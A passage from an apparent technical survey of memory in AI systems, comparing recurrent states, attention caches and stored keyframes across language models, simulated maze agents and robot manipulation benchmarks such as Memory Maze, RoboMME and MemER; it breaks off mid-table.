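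A model can also store a whole text but read only a small part of it at each step. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which each attention query reads 2,048 positions chosen by a small network. The model scored 94.6 on RULER with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. It has 688 billion parameters, so its score can't be compared directly with Kimi Linear's, but it shows that a model can recall well while reading less than 1% of a long text at each step. This approach mainly saves reading time, since the model still has to store entries it might read later.

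*Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) also tries to reduce storage. In the usual hybrid, the attention layers store every token, including those the recurrent layers could have retained. The paper tests models that keep only half the cache.

Combining recurrence and attention can also solve tasks that neither handles well alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies a task in which the item to look up depends on whether a count is odd or even (its parity). Under the paper's assumptions about numerical precision, a hybrid can solve this task with a fixed number of intermediate steps. Gated DeltaNet alone cannot solve it with a fixed number of steps, and attention alone needs more steps as the input grows.

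A large recurrent state can slow a model down on short inputs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in a code-completion model with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. Every hybrid the developers measured was substantially slower on short inputs than a pure attention model of the same size. With only a few tokens to remember, the attention cache is tiny, but the recurrent layers still have to read and update their full matrices at every step. The software for recurrent layers was also less optimised at the time. The developers chose attention for their short inputs, though they considered hybrids very attractive for long texts and large batches.

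## Simulated rooms and mazes: how training decides what a memory keeps

The LSTMs that failed in the T-maze and the copying task had room for the information but had not learned to keep it. In simulated buildings and 3D mazes, researchers have tried to teach a memory what to keep by training it on reward alone, on predicting what the agent will see, or on the positions of objects. The choice of training signal can change an agent's score a great deal even when its memory stays the same size.

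*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a larger memory is enough by comparing three agents. Two learned from reward, one with an LSTM and the other with a stored memory. The third, MERLIN, had a stored memory trained by prediction. At each step, MERLIN predicts a compact description of what comes next, corrects it when the observation arrives, and saves the result as a new entry. A separate network reads the memory and chooses the actions. The team blocked this network's error signal from reaching the part that writes the memory, so MERLIN had to learn what to store from its predictions.

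The tasks included a card-matching game and finding the way back to a goal in a 3D building. MERLIN outperformed both other agents. One of them had a stored memory trained by reward, so a lack of space can't explain its weaker results. Wayne and colleagues concluded that an agent also has to store the right information in the right format.

One likely reason is that a stored entry contains only what the image network has learned to extract. If the network has not yet learned from reward to tell two doors apart, saving its output for every frame will not help the agent find the right door later. SPTM, the frame-storing agent from the 2018 maze experiment, avoided this problem because its image networks learned from labelled pairs of views.

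### A map learned from reward alone

Reward alone can sometimes be enough to train a useful memory. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* describes agents with ordinary LSTMs, trained only on reward, that learned to cross unfamiliar houses without vision.

The agent had to walk to a point whose coordinates were given relative to the start. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. At every step it received the goal's coordinates and its own exact position and heading, so it never had to remember where it was. But it could learn about walls only by bumping into them.

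The team trained the agents in 483 scanned buildings and tested them on 1,008 routes in 18 others. In the results below, path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counted as zero:

| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind LSTM agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| "Bug" algorithm with advice | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

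The bug algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. This version also received advice at each wall on whether to go left or right. The LSTM agent took shorter routes even without this advice. The agent with the camera came from other work and had trained on a larger set of buildings.

To find out how far back the LSTM's memory reached, the team cleared its state before each decision and fed it only the latest $k$ observations. With $k=1$, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agent walked 89 metres on average.

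The figure of 1,000 is approximate. A shortened history resembles an episode that began somewhere else, which might hurt the LSTM's performance even if the missing steps contained nothing useful. So the team also trained agents with a fixed $k$ from the start. These did better than the original agent with the same limit, but even at 256 steps, the most the team could manage, they did not match the original agent with its full history, so information from more than 256 steps back was apparently useful.

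This range is longer than the 256-step stretches of experience on which the team trained the network. If the error signal stopped at the edge of each stretch, as it usually does with this method, the LSTM learned to keep information for about four times as long as any error signal travelled. This is possible because the network applies the same rule at every step, as in the T-maze.

### What the state contained

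The team then tested what the LSTM had stored by giving its final state to a second agent, which had trained separately to use such a state. The second agent started from the same point with the same goal. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

Part of this difference comes from the choice of routes rather than from memory. The second agent attempted only the routes that the first had completed, and counting only those routes would raise the first agent's figure to about 66%. A better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty state, which scored 13 points lower than those that inherited one. A state from an untrained LSTM moved along the same routes was no better than an empty one, so the LSTM had to learn to record the building.

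The inherited state helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it was more than a list of actions to repeat. It also let the second agent avoid detours. The team marked loops by hand in 216 of the first agent's routes and found at least one in 62% of them. The loops averaged 101 steps. The second agent skipped many of them and sometimes cut through space the first had never entered.

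A separate network, the decoder, could also draw a rough floor plan from the state. Its plans overlapped the true ones by 32.5% when it used the trained LSTM's state and by 12.5% when it used an untrained LSTM's state, where 100% is a perfect match. Some predictions were correct for places the agent had not visited. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. The decoder learned some of these patterns of typical buildings during its own training.

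When the team tried to recover the agent's past positions from the state, the errors were larger for positions on detours. This loss did little harm here, because detours don't help the agent reach the goal. It could matter a great deal to an agent that receives its question later, such as the office robot, since the question might be about something it passed on a detour.

### Why reward was enough

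Four features of this training made it easier for the LSTM to learn a map. The first is that the reward came at every step. The agent gained or lost points according to how much its move shortened or lengthened the shortest walkable route to the goal, so if it forgot a wall and turned back into a dead end, it lost points immediately. In the terms Ni and colleagues used for the T-maze, the task needed a long memory but only short credit assignment.

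The input was also simple. Each observation had only seven numbers for the goal, position and heading, so the network did not have to learn to interpret images before it could learn to remember. It trained for around 2 billion steps, 25 times the 80 million action steps that Savinov and colleagues gave their LSTM in 2018.

The variety of buildings was probably just as important. When the team trained a blind agent in a single building, with coordinates fixed to that building, the agent memorized the shortest paths. It succeeded every time there but never in a new building. The 2018 LSTM also trained in only one layout, which may have had the same effect.

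The evidence for a map was weaker when the agent had a depth camera. When the team tried to decode floor plans from the agent's state, the trained agent scored lower than an untrained one on overlap (40.1% to 42.9%) but higher on accuracy balanced between free and blocked space (61.8% to 53.1%). The team suspects that an agent with vision can find easier ways to solve the task and so has less need for a map. It could also have a sparser kind of map, such as a list of connected places, which this decoder would miss.

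### The Memory Maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, designed a task that an agent can't do well without memory. The agent is in a random maze with three to six coloured objects. The border of its view shows the colour of the object it should find next. When it touches that object, it gets one point and the border changes colour. The layout stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers the maze can go straight to each object instead of searching again.

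The mazes come in four sizes, from 9×9 to 15×15, and episodes last from 1,000 steps (about 4 minutes) in the smallest to 4,000 steps (about 17 minutes) in the largest. Even an untrained agent sometimes starts near the right object and gets a point by luck, which gives it a reward to learn from.

The team tested two kinds of agent. IMPALA has an LSTM and learns from reward. Dreamer learns a world model, which is a network that predicts observations and rewards, and then practises inside the model's predictions. Its memory is a GRU. These are the average numbers of points per episode after 100 million steps of training:

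| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees the full layout | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, state reset in training | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, state carried over, plus object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

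The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes of each size. This player scored slowly at first and faster later, as one would expect if the task depends on memory.

### Carrying the state across segments

The first two Dreamer rows show the effect of a small change in training. Dreamer learns from segments of 48 steps, or 12 seconds of play. The standard version starts every segment with an empty state, so during training the network never has to use information more than 48 steps old, although in a real episode it has to remember for thousands of steps.

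In the changed version, Pasukonis and colleagues replayed each episode in order and passed the final state of one segment to the next. The error signal still stopped at the edge of each segment, but the state passed in could now contain information from several minutes earlier. The network could learn to read this information and keep it for another 48 steps. The score rose from 20.4 to 31.4 in the 11×11 maze and almost doubled in the 13×13 maze, but the gain was small in the largest maze.

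### Training on where the objects are

For the last row of the table, the team added a second task, in which a small network predicted the position of every object from Dreamer's recurrent state. Its errors also trained the recurrent network. The architecture and the size of the state stayed the same, but the score in the 11×11 maze rose from 31.4 to 44.5, which matches the human player's score.

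So the state had been large enough to support a much better score, but ordinary training had not taught the network to use it well. The extra task relied on object positions from the simulator, which an agent would not normally have, so Pasukonis and colleagues present the result as a diagnosis and exclude it from the benchmark. Even with the extra task, the agent scored 14.7 in the 15×15 maze, far below the human's 67.7.

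A second experiment makes the same comparison without the complications of exploring and choosing actions. The team trained networks on recordings of a scripted agent moving through mazes, then trained a separate network to read the walls and object positions from their states. Usually the reading network's errors did not affect the memory. In one version they did, so the memory learned directly what it would have to report. The first two columns give the share of maze squares classified correctly as wall or open, and the last two give the squared error in object positions, where lower is better:

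| Memory | 9×9 walls | 15×15 walls | 9×9 objects | 15×15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same guess every time | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| None, current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| GRU trained to predict | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| Dreamer's world model, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| GRU trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

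The two GRUs had the same architecture. In small mazes, the one trained on the answers identified the walls almost perfectly. In large mazes, it was clearly more accurate than the GRU trained to predict, which did hardly better than a network without memory. The walls of a 15×15 maze take at most 225 bits, one per square, and Dreamer's recurrent state has 2,048 numbers, so capacity is very unlikely to be the limit.

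### Prediction has a cost too

The Memory Maze scores don't support the idea that prediction always trains memory better than reward does, despite MERLIN's success with prediction. Dreamer scored higher in the two smaller mazes and IMPALA in the two larger ones. In the largest, IMPALA scored 17.7 and Dreamer 5.6, even though IMPALA's LSTM had only 256 cells.

Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that a world model is trained to remember as much of its surroundings as possible, which may shorten its memory. An agent trained on reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect its score. An object in the next room may be essential for the task, but forgetting it adds little to a world model's training error, since most frames show only walls and floor. The gain from the added object task fits this explanation.

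The agents differed in more than their training signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. IMPALA collected experience from 128 mazes at once and Dreamer from eight. After 400 million training steps, IMPALA scored 27.7 in the largest maze, but its progress was levelling off.

### A state-space world model

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, kept the idea of learning by prediction and replaced Dreamer's GRU with a state-space model. They call the agent Recall to Imagine, or R2I. In each layer, a linear update carries the memory forward, and a second equation produces the output:

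$$x_n = \bar A x_{n-1} + \bar B u_n, \qquad y_n = \bar C x_n + \bar D u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the input, $x_n$ is the state, and the four matrices are learned. Linear updates let the model process a whole training sequence in parallel, but only if Dreamer's image encoder does not depend on the recurrent state. The team removed that dependence, which did not hurt performance in their tests. R2I ran up to nine times as fast as DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer it builds on.

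In the 2024 results, after 400 million steps or two weeks of training, R2I scored above the human player in the 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 mazes, but not in the 15×15 maze. It roughly matched Dreamer in the smallest maze and clearly beat Dreamer and IMPALA in the other three. These agents could train for up to four times as many steps as those in the 2022 table, so the scores are not directly comparable. A fixed-size state can therefore do better than a person in mazes where the 2022 agents were far behind.

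R2I also shows how an agent can fail to use information that its memory contains. In a GRU, the vector that passes to the next step is also the output that the rest of the agent uses. R2I separates the two. The state $x$ carries the memory forward, and further layers turn each layer's output into a vector $h$, which the world model uses for its predictions. In tasks that depend on memory, learning could break down when Samsami and colleagues gave the policy $h$ without $x$, but the policy learned when they gave it $x$ instead, although the memory was the same in both cases.

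Giving the policy both vectors did not always work best either. The world model keeps changing during training, so the meaning of its features shifts while the policy is learning to use them. The team used both vectors in the Memory Maze and only $x$ in some other tasks.

R2I's memory looks much shorter in simpler tests. In one, the agent sees a signal in its first observation and has to act on it at the end of the episode. DreamerV3 learned this with delays of up to about 30 steps, and Samsami and colleagues estimate R2I's range at about 100 steps. An episode in the Memory Maze lasts thousands of steps, but the agent passes the same objects and corridors many times and can refresh its memory of them, so a high score doesn't require remembering a single glimpse for 4,000 steps.

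### Where a plain GRU still wins

Newer memory architectures do not always train well. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) compared a GRU with a transformer and a state-space model called S4d. Their agents learn from recordings that contain no rewards. They then receive a new task as a few thousand scored examples and must perform it without further training.

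The method learns two networks. One, $F$, summarises where an action will lead, and the other, $B$, summarises the situations the agent could reach. Their product $F^\top B$ estimates how much time the agent will spend in each situation. A new task becomes a vector $z$, the average of $B$ over the scored examples weighted by reward $R$, and the agent picks the action with the highest value:

$$z = \mathbb{E}[R\,B], \qquad Q = F^\top z$$

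If the observations are incomplete, $F$ can misidentify the agent's situation and $B$ can misidentify the task. Jeen and colleagues tested three simulated walking robots, either adding noise to the observations or deleting each one with a probability of 20%. In five of six cases, agents without memory scored less than half as much as an agent that saw everything. Giving them the last four observations helped two of the robots but made the third worse. A GRU that read the last 32 steps did better than the agents given four observations, except on one robot, where the two were similar.

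Jeen and colleagues then replaced the GRU with a transformer or S4d, giving each memory a state of 1,024 numbers. Both did worse than the GRU in all three tests, and neither could be trained stably at this scale. Training collapsed when both $F$ and $B$ used one of these memories, although each memory worked reasonably well when only $F$ or only $B$ used it. The team suspects that $F$ and $B$ together learned a degenerate representation.

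This comparison is weak evidence about long histories. It used only one robot, with deleted observations, and five consecutive observations go missing only about once in 3,000 times, so all three memories mostly had to fill gaps of a few steps. The GRU won here because it was easier to train.

### The same memories on three tasks

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) show in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* how much the ranking depends on the task and the reward. They trained five recurrent memories with the same algorithm and settings: the gated networks GRU and LSTM; RetNet and Gated DeltaNet, which keep a matrix as their state; and Mamba-2, a state-space model.

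In the first task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent needs to remember which squares were safe. In the second, it has to find a cue near the start and use it later to choose a direction at a junction. In the third, it receives ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order.

The team also tried an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for seeing something new in the current episode. The bonus compares the current observation with earlier ones from the same episode and does not depend on the agent's recurrent state. The table shows success rates when the main reward comes only at the end, without and with a bonus called E3B:

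| Memory | Hidden path | Cue and junction | Ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 50% → 98% | 91% → 93% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 86% → 76% | 1% → 1% |

In the junction task, the agent saw only a 3×3 area around itself and had to search for the cue. Without the bonus, the LSTM did no better than guessing. When the bonus rewarded exploration, the same LSTM remembered the cue almost every time. The earlier failure came from not searching for the cue rather than from poor memory, as in Ni and colleagues' active T-maze.

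On the hidden path, better training helped every memory but widened the gap between them, so training isn't the whole explanation. All five memories did badly at first, and the bonus then helped RetNet and Gated DeltaNet far more than the gated networks. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried rewarding each step of progress along the path, which trains the necessary memory more directly. Without any bonus, this reward raised the GRU to 31%, the LSTM to 26% and RetNet to 75%.

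More frequent reward did not help by itself. When the team gave the agents small rewards for revisiting squares, success without the exploration bonus fell to between 2% and 7%. A small penalty for each step off the path lowered it to zero, even though the best strategy was still to find the path. The agents learned to stay on safe squares they had already visited. The exploration bonus reversed most of the drop in both cases.

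On the ten symbols, the ranking reversed and the gated networks won easily. The bonus made almost no difference, since the symbols appear on a fixed schedule and there is nothing to explore. The team used one configuration for all the memories, so RetNet and Mamba-2 might have done better with settings chosen for each.

R2I's results suggest that a state-space memory can learn this kind of task under different training. The ten-symbol task is modified from Autoencode, a POPGym puzzle. Samsami and colleagues found that R2I beat all 13 of POPGym's standard agents on the easy and medium versions of Autoencode, including reward-trained agents with a GRU and an LSTM. R2I's world model had to predict the reward for each answer, which it could do well only by remembering the sequence. The two studies used different state-space models and sequence lengths, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect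 of prediction. Training Mamba-2 as part of a world model on the same ten symbols would test that effect more directly.

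## Sixteen robot tasks that need memory: stored frames against recurrent states

The agents in most of the earlier comparisons differed in more than their memory. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by building 14 versions of one pretrained robot policy, each with a different memory or a different way of reading it. The policy is π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Without memory, it succeeded in 17.9% of trials. The best version with a recurrent state succeeded in 22.4%, and the best with stored frames in 44.5%.

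The benchmark has 16 tasks on a simulated tabletop, in four groups:

| Group | What the robot has to remember | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | how often something has happened | Press a button exactly when a moving cube reaches its target for the third time |
| Permanence | where hidden objects are | Watch containers cover coloured cubes and swap places, then lift the one over the green cube |
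| Reference | which object or place is meant | Watch a cube visit several targets in turn, then put it on the second one |
| Imitation | how a movement went | Watch the arm trace a path across some targets, then retrace it |

Nine of the sixteen tasks open with a video that the robot needs later, much as agents in the 2018 mazes saw footage before receiving their goal. Episodes average 481 steps, and the averages for individual tasks range from 208 to 1,134. Dai and colleagues trained each version of the policy on all the tasks together, by imitation of 100 demonstrations per task. They tested it on 50 new episodes per task and averaged the results over nine runs.

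### Three kinds of memory

Every version had a budget of 512 memory tokens, where a token is one of a transformer's input vectors. The policy uses the same number for its two current camera images.

The simplest memory consists of language subgoals. A vision-language model receives the current image, the subgoals it has already written and the opening video if there is one, then writes the next subgoal, such as "pick up the green cube". A "grounded" version adds the cube's coordinates in the image. The subgoals came from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model fine-tuned on the tasks, from Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning, or from the simulator, which provided perfect subgoals.

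The second kind keeps visual tokens from past frames, which the team chose by either frame sampling or token dropping. Frame sampling takes 32 evenly spaced frames from the history and shrinks each from 256 tokens to 16, which fills the budget exactly. In an episode of 1,134 steps, the frames are about 35 steps apart. The selection shifts as the episode gets longer, so the robot has to keep more frames than the policy reads at once. Token dropping divides each frame into 64 patches and keeps the ones whose colours changed most from a slightly earlier frame, along with the whole first frame. This saves space when most of the scene is still, but it can discard the surroundings that show where a moving object is.

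The team also tried two recurrent memories. One updates fast weights by test-time training. The other is a recurrent memory transformer, which has 512 memory slots that read each new frame by attention. If $S_j$ contains the slots after frame $j$ and $o_j$ the frame's tokens, the update is

$$S_j = \operatorname{Attention}\big(\text{queries}=S_{j-1},\;\text{keys and values}=[o_j;\,S_{j-1}]\big).$$

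Both recurrent memories process at most 64 frames, normally one every 16 steps.

### Three ways to read the memory

Subgoals are text, so the policy takes them as input along with its instruction. The team tried three ways to connect the other memories to π0.5, which has one part that processes images and language and another, the action expert, that produces movements.

The first design adds the memory tokens to the policy's ordinary input. This needs no new weights, but the memory tokens and current images then pass through the same layers and may interfere with each other. A second design gives the memory its own 18-layer transformer, which only the action expert can use.

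The third, called the modulator, lets each layer of the action expert attend to the memory and turn what it finds into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for its own features $s$:

$$\hat{s} = \gamma \odot \operatorname{Norm}(s) + \beta$$

Training starts from $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, where the memory has no effect, so the policy can learn to use it gradually.

The connection mattered a lot for frame sampling, which scored 30.7% as ordinary input, 36.3% with its own transformer and 44.5% with the modulator. Test-time training scored between 22.0% and 22.4% with all three.

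### The scores

Dai and colleagues also tested the method that Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MemER*, where a vision-language model chooses past images to keep and uses them to write subgoals. The table gives success rates for the best version of each memory, leaving out the perfect subgoals:

| Memory | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
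| None | 17.9% | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% |
| Recurrent memory transformer | 20.2% | 34.1% | 15.8% | 21.1% | 9.7% |
| Test-time training | 22.4% | 36.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 10.8% |
| Grounded subgoals | 32.7% | 38.0% | 39.3% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Token dropping | 38.0% | 52.3% | 26.8% | 34.7% | 38.3% |
| MemER | 42.4% | 48.8% | 53.2% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| Frame sampling | 44.5% | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% |
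| Humans | 90.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% |

The human participants watched the episode in short clips and picked the next action from a list, and a planner carried it out perfectly. Their score therefore reflects memory and judgement but not motor skill. The robot policy reached 84.1% when given perfect grounded subgoals, so most of its failures without them came from not knowing what to do or where to do it.

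Frame sampling's small lead over MemER hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | No memory | Test-time training | Grounded subgoals | MemER | Frame sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a cube a set number of times | 42.9% | 63.8% | 92.7% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Swing a cube a set number of times | 35.6% | 41.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Stop a moving cube on time | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
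| Find a cube covered during the video | 20.4% | 31.8% | 88.7% | 81.3% | 32.7% |
| Find a cube covered while pressing a button | 22.2% | 22.4% | 24.0% | 72.0% | 25.1% |
| Retrace a path across targets | 2.9% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| Retrace a path around sticks | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 66.7% |

Frame sampling did best when the robot needed to remember the path or timing of a movement, which is hard to describe in a short sentence. Token dropping scored 5.3% on the task of stopping the cube. Dai and colleagues suggest that it had discarded information about the surroundings that the policy needed to judge distance.

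The two hidden-cube tasks are almost the same, but grounded subgoals scored 88.7% when the containers cover the cubes during the opening video and 24.0% when they do so while the robot is pressing a button. In the first task, the subgoal model receives the video of the cubes being covered. In the second, it has only the current image and its own earlier subgoals, which are unlikely to mention where each colour was. MemER can keep an image from before the cubes were covered.

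Frame sampling did poorly even though it kept frames from both tasks. Low resolution may be part of the reason, since each of its 16 tokens covers a block of 64×64 pixels, possibly too coarse to locate a small cube. It can't be the whole explanation, because token dropping used blocks a quarter of that size and did hardly any better. The arm was able to do the task, scoring 98.8% on the video version when given perfect subgoals with coordinates. The score was 33.1% when the coordinates were left out.

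In a task where the robot had to insert a peg into a box, even perfect grounded subgoals gave a score of only 15.6%. Low scores on this task mainly reflect the difficulty of controlling the arm, so they are weak evidence about memory.

### Why the recurrent versions did so badly

Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the recurrent versions' lower scores. The recurrent memory transformer has 512 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or 524,288 numbers in total, and the fast weights are about as large. Storing a path across a few targets needs very little of that space. Even with a budget of 64 tokens, enough for four frames, frame sampling scored 30.4%, higher than any recurrent version with 512.

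The recurrent networks also received more detailed input, up to 4,096 tokens (64 frames of 64 tokens each), while frame sampling passed 512 tokens to the policy. Truncated backpropagation does not explain the result either, because the error signal travelled back through all 64 recurrent steps.

Dai and colleagues think the likely cause is unstable training, because they fine-tuned π0.5 with shallow recurrent layers that were not part of its pretraining. The recurrent parts had fewer than 10 million of the model's 3.2 billion parameters. They suggest building recurrence more deeply into the network and pretraining the network to use it.

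The spread of the scores gives this explanation some support. Across the nine runs, the standard deviation was 1.3 to 2.7 points for the recurrent versions and 0.7 to 1.2 for those with stored visual tokens. But all six recurrent versions averaged between 18.1% and 22.4%, so a few bad runs can't account for a gap of 22 points. A direct test of the explanation would need deeper recurrent layers, which none of the 14 versions had.

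The recurrent versions also trained on smaller batches. They needed more memory during training, so the team used 16 examples per update instead of 64, for a total of 1.28 million examples instead of 5.12 million over 80,000 updates. The policy without memory trained on the larger number and still scored slightly lower, so the smaller batches can't have badly damaged basic motor skills, but they could have made it harder to learn what to remember. The effect of smaller batches is also harder to measure for test-time training, because the team trained on the last eight recurrent steps of each example rather than only the final one, which gives more predictions per update but from fewer episodes.

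Equal batches would have required much more computing time. Test-time training took five to six days with the small batch, while the versions with stored visual tokens took three to four days with the large one. Each training example therefore took roughly six times as long with test-time training.

### Did the policies use the video?

Rathi (2026), in *RoboMME-Interference*, ran a test much like the one missing from the 2018 maze experiment. He took the trained policies that Dai and colleagues had released and ran them on the nine video tasks, with and without the video in memory:

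| Memory and connection | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| Frame sampling, modulator | 18.2% | 45.3% |
| Frame sampling, own transformer | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| Frame sampling, ordinary input | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Test-time training, own transformer | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| Test-time training, ordinary input | 16.9% | 15.3% |

Each score comes from 450 episodes and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The policies with test-time training had no measurable gain from the video. No version of these policies with the modulator had been released, so the fair comparison is with the other two frame-sampling policies, which gained about 9 points rather than 27.

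The test doesn't show whether the fast weights failed to record the video or the policy failed to read them. Training a separate network to recover the demonstrated path from the fast weights would help distinguish the two, as it did for maze layouts. The way the policy reads the fast weights may be part of the problem, because its 512 memory tokens are the fast weights' outputs for the latest eight frames. Information from the video can reach the policy only by changing those outputs.

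A model can also fail to use stored frames. When Dai and colleagues added frame sampling to a different robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, it scored 9.6%, against an average of 9.3% without memory. They could only add the frames to the ordinary input, because this model has no separate action expert and the modulator made training unstable. Subgoals raised the model's score to 21.6%.

### When most of the history is irrelevant

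Even spacing works well only if a good share of the history is useful. Rathi placed one, three or seven unrelated sessions between the video and the task. The success rate of frame sampling with the modulator fell from 45.3% to 38.4%, 30.0% and 19.3%, respectively. The last figure is about the same as the success rate without the video.

Each unrelated session added 32 frames, as many as the policy reads in total. If the useful video is also 32 frames long, then after seven unrelated sessions only about four of the 32 sampled frames come from it.

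Rathi fixed this without retraining the policy. His program split the history wherever the scene changed abruptly, found the session containing the frame most similar to the robot's current view, and passed only that session to the policy. Success stayed between 43.6% and 44.7% at every level of interference tested. Rathi points out that retrieval was easy here because the video looked like the robot's current view and the sessions had clear boundaries.

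### The same methods on a real arm

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot, with four tasks modelled on the simulated ones and ten trials of each. They used a larger budget of 2,048 memory tokens and did not test a recurrent version.

| Task | No memory | Grounded subgoals | Frame sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a set number of fruits in a bin | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Find the cup that hides a cube | 1 | 3 | 5 |
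| Pick up the same blocks as in a video | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Draw the pattern shown in a video | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total successes out of 40 | 4 | 19 | 25 |

The difference between 19 and 25 could easily be chance. The advantage of either memory over none is much clearer. The results also resemble those from the simulation, with subgoals better for counting and stored frames better for copying a movement.

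### MemER: letting a model choose the keyframes

A robot can store only keyframes, single images likely to be needed later, instead of sampling frames evenly. In MemER, a fine-tuned vision-language model receives the latest eight frames, about four seconds of video, and the keyframes already kept. About once a second, it writes an instruction for π0.5, which controls the arm, and nominates any of the eight frames that seem worth keeping.

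Each frame stays in view for several predictions, so the model may nominate it, or a frame next to it, more than once. MemER groups nominations that are at most five frames apart and keeps the median of each group. If the model nominates frames 20, 21, 21, 23 and 31, MemER keeps frames 21 and 31. It rarely needs more than eight keyframes.

People had to teach the model which frames to nominate. For each type of subtask, an annotator decided whether the first frame, the last frame or none was informative, and a program applied that rule to all 50 demonstrations of the task. For example, the last frame of looking into a bin counts as a keyframe because it shows what is inside, while resetting the duster has no keyframe.

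Sridhar and colleagues tested MemER on three real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each. In one, the robot had to find three objects in opaque bins, one request at a time, without searching any bin twice. In another, it had to scoop two foods into bowls, with an exact number of scoops of each. In the third, it took objects off two shelves, dusted the shelves and put everything back in place.

| What the high-level model saw | Objects found (of 60) | Found without extra searching (of 60) | Scoops too many or too few | Shelves dusted (of 40) | Objects put back (of 40) |
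|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 32 | 25 | 61 | 9 | 12 |
| Latest 8 frames | 38 | 31 | 26 | 28 | 23 |
| Latest 32 frames | 47 | 41 | 12 | 22 | 24 |
| Latest 8 frames and keyframes | 59 | 57 | 1 | 39 | 38 |
| A person gave the instructions | 58 | 58 | 0 | 38 | 35 |

With keyframes, the robot performed as well as it did when a person chose its instructions. Thirty-two recent frames cover only about 16 seconds, and processing them took a second per decision, close to the longest delay that still allows control of the arm.

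The team also tried storing the model's past instructions as text instead of keyframes, and the robot then found only 40 of the 60 objects. While looking for ketchup, the robot may see a toy block in the same bin. An image records the block, which helps if someone asks for it later, but an instruction about ketchup doesn't mention it. Storing text along with the images made counting worse, with 13 wrong scoops instead of 1. The model relied too much on its latest written instruction, even when the arm had failed to carry it out.

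These tests compare keyframes with other frames and with text, but not with a recurrent state. They also suit a memory of separate events, since a few images can show which bins the robot has checked or how many scoops it has served. In RoboMME, MemER did much worse than frame sampling on tasks where the robot had to copy a continuous path. It also needed nearly five times as much computation as π0.5 alone. Because MemER never deletes a keyframe, its memory could become too large in tasks that last for hours.

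### KEMO: storing a frame when the arm slows down

Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *KEMO*, choose keyframes without a language model or human labels. A robot arm usually slows down when it grasps, places or releases something. If $\bar\delta_t$ is the average movement of the joints over a short recent window, KEMO computes

$$S_t = \frac{1}{1+\bar\delta_t}$$

and treats each peak as a possible event. The arm may also pause without changing anything, so KEMO compares the new image with the last keyframe and keeps it only if the two differ enough. It stores 16 tokens per keyframe, the same as frame sampling in RoboMME.

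To read the memory, the current image's tokens $X_t$ attend to the stored ones, producing $X'_t$. A learned gate $g$ then controls how much of the result to add:

$$\hat X_t = X_t + \sigma\big(g([X_t;X'_t])\big)\cdot X'_t$$

The gate starts almost closed, so the untrained memory does not disrupt π0.5. During training, mistakes within three steps of a keyframe count eight times as much as others.

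The team tested KEMO on six real tasks with two robot arms, lasting 830 to 2,846 steps on average, or 28 to 95 seconds. These are the successes in 12 trials of each:

| Task | Steps | π0.5 without memory | KEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
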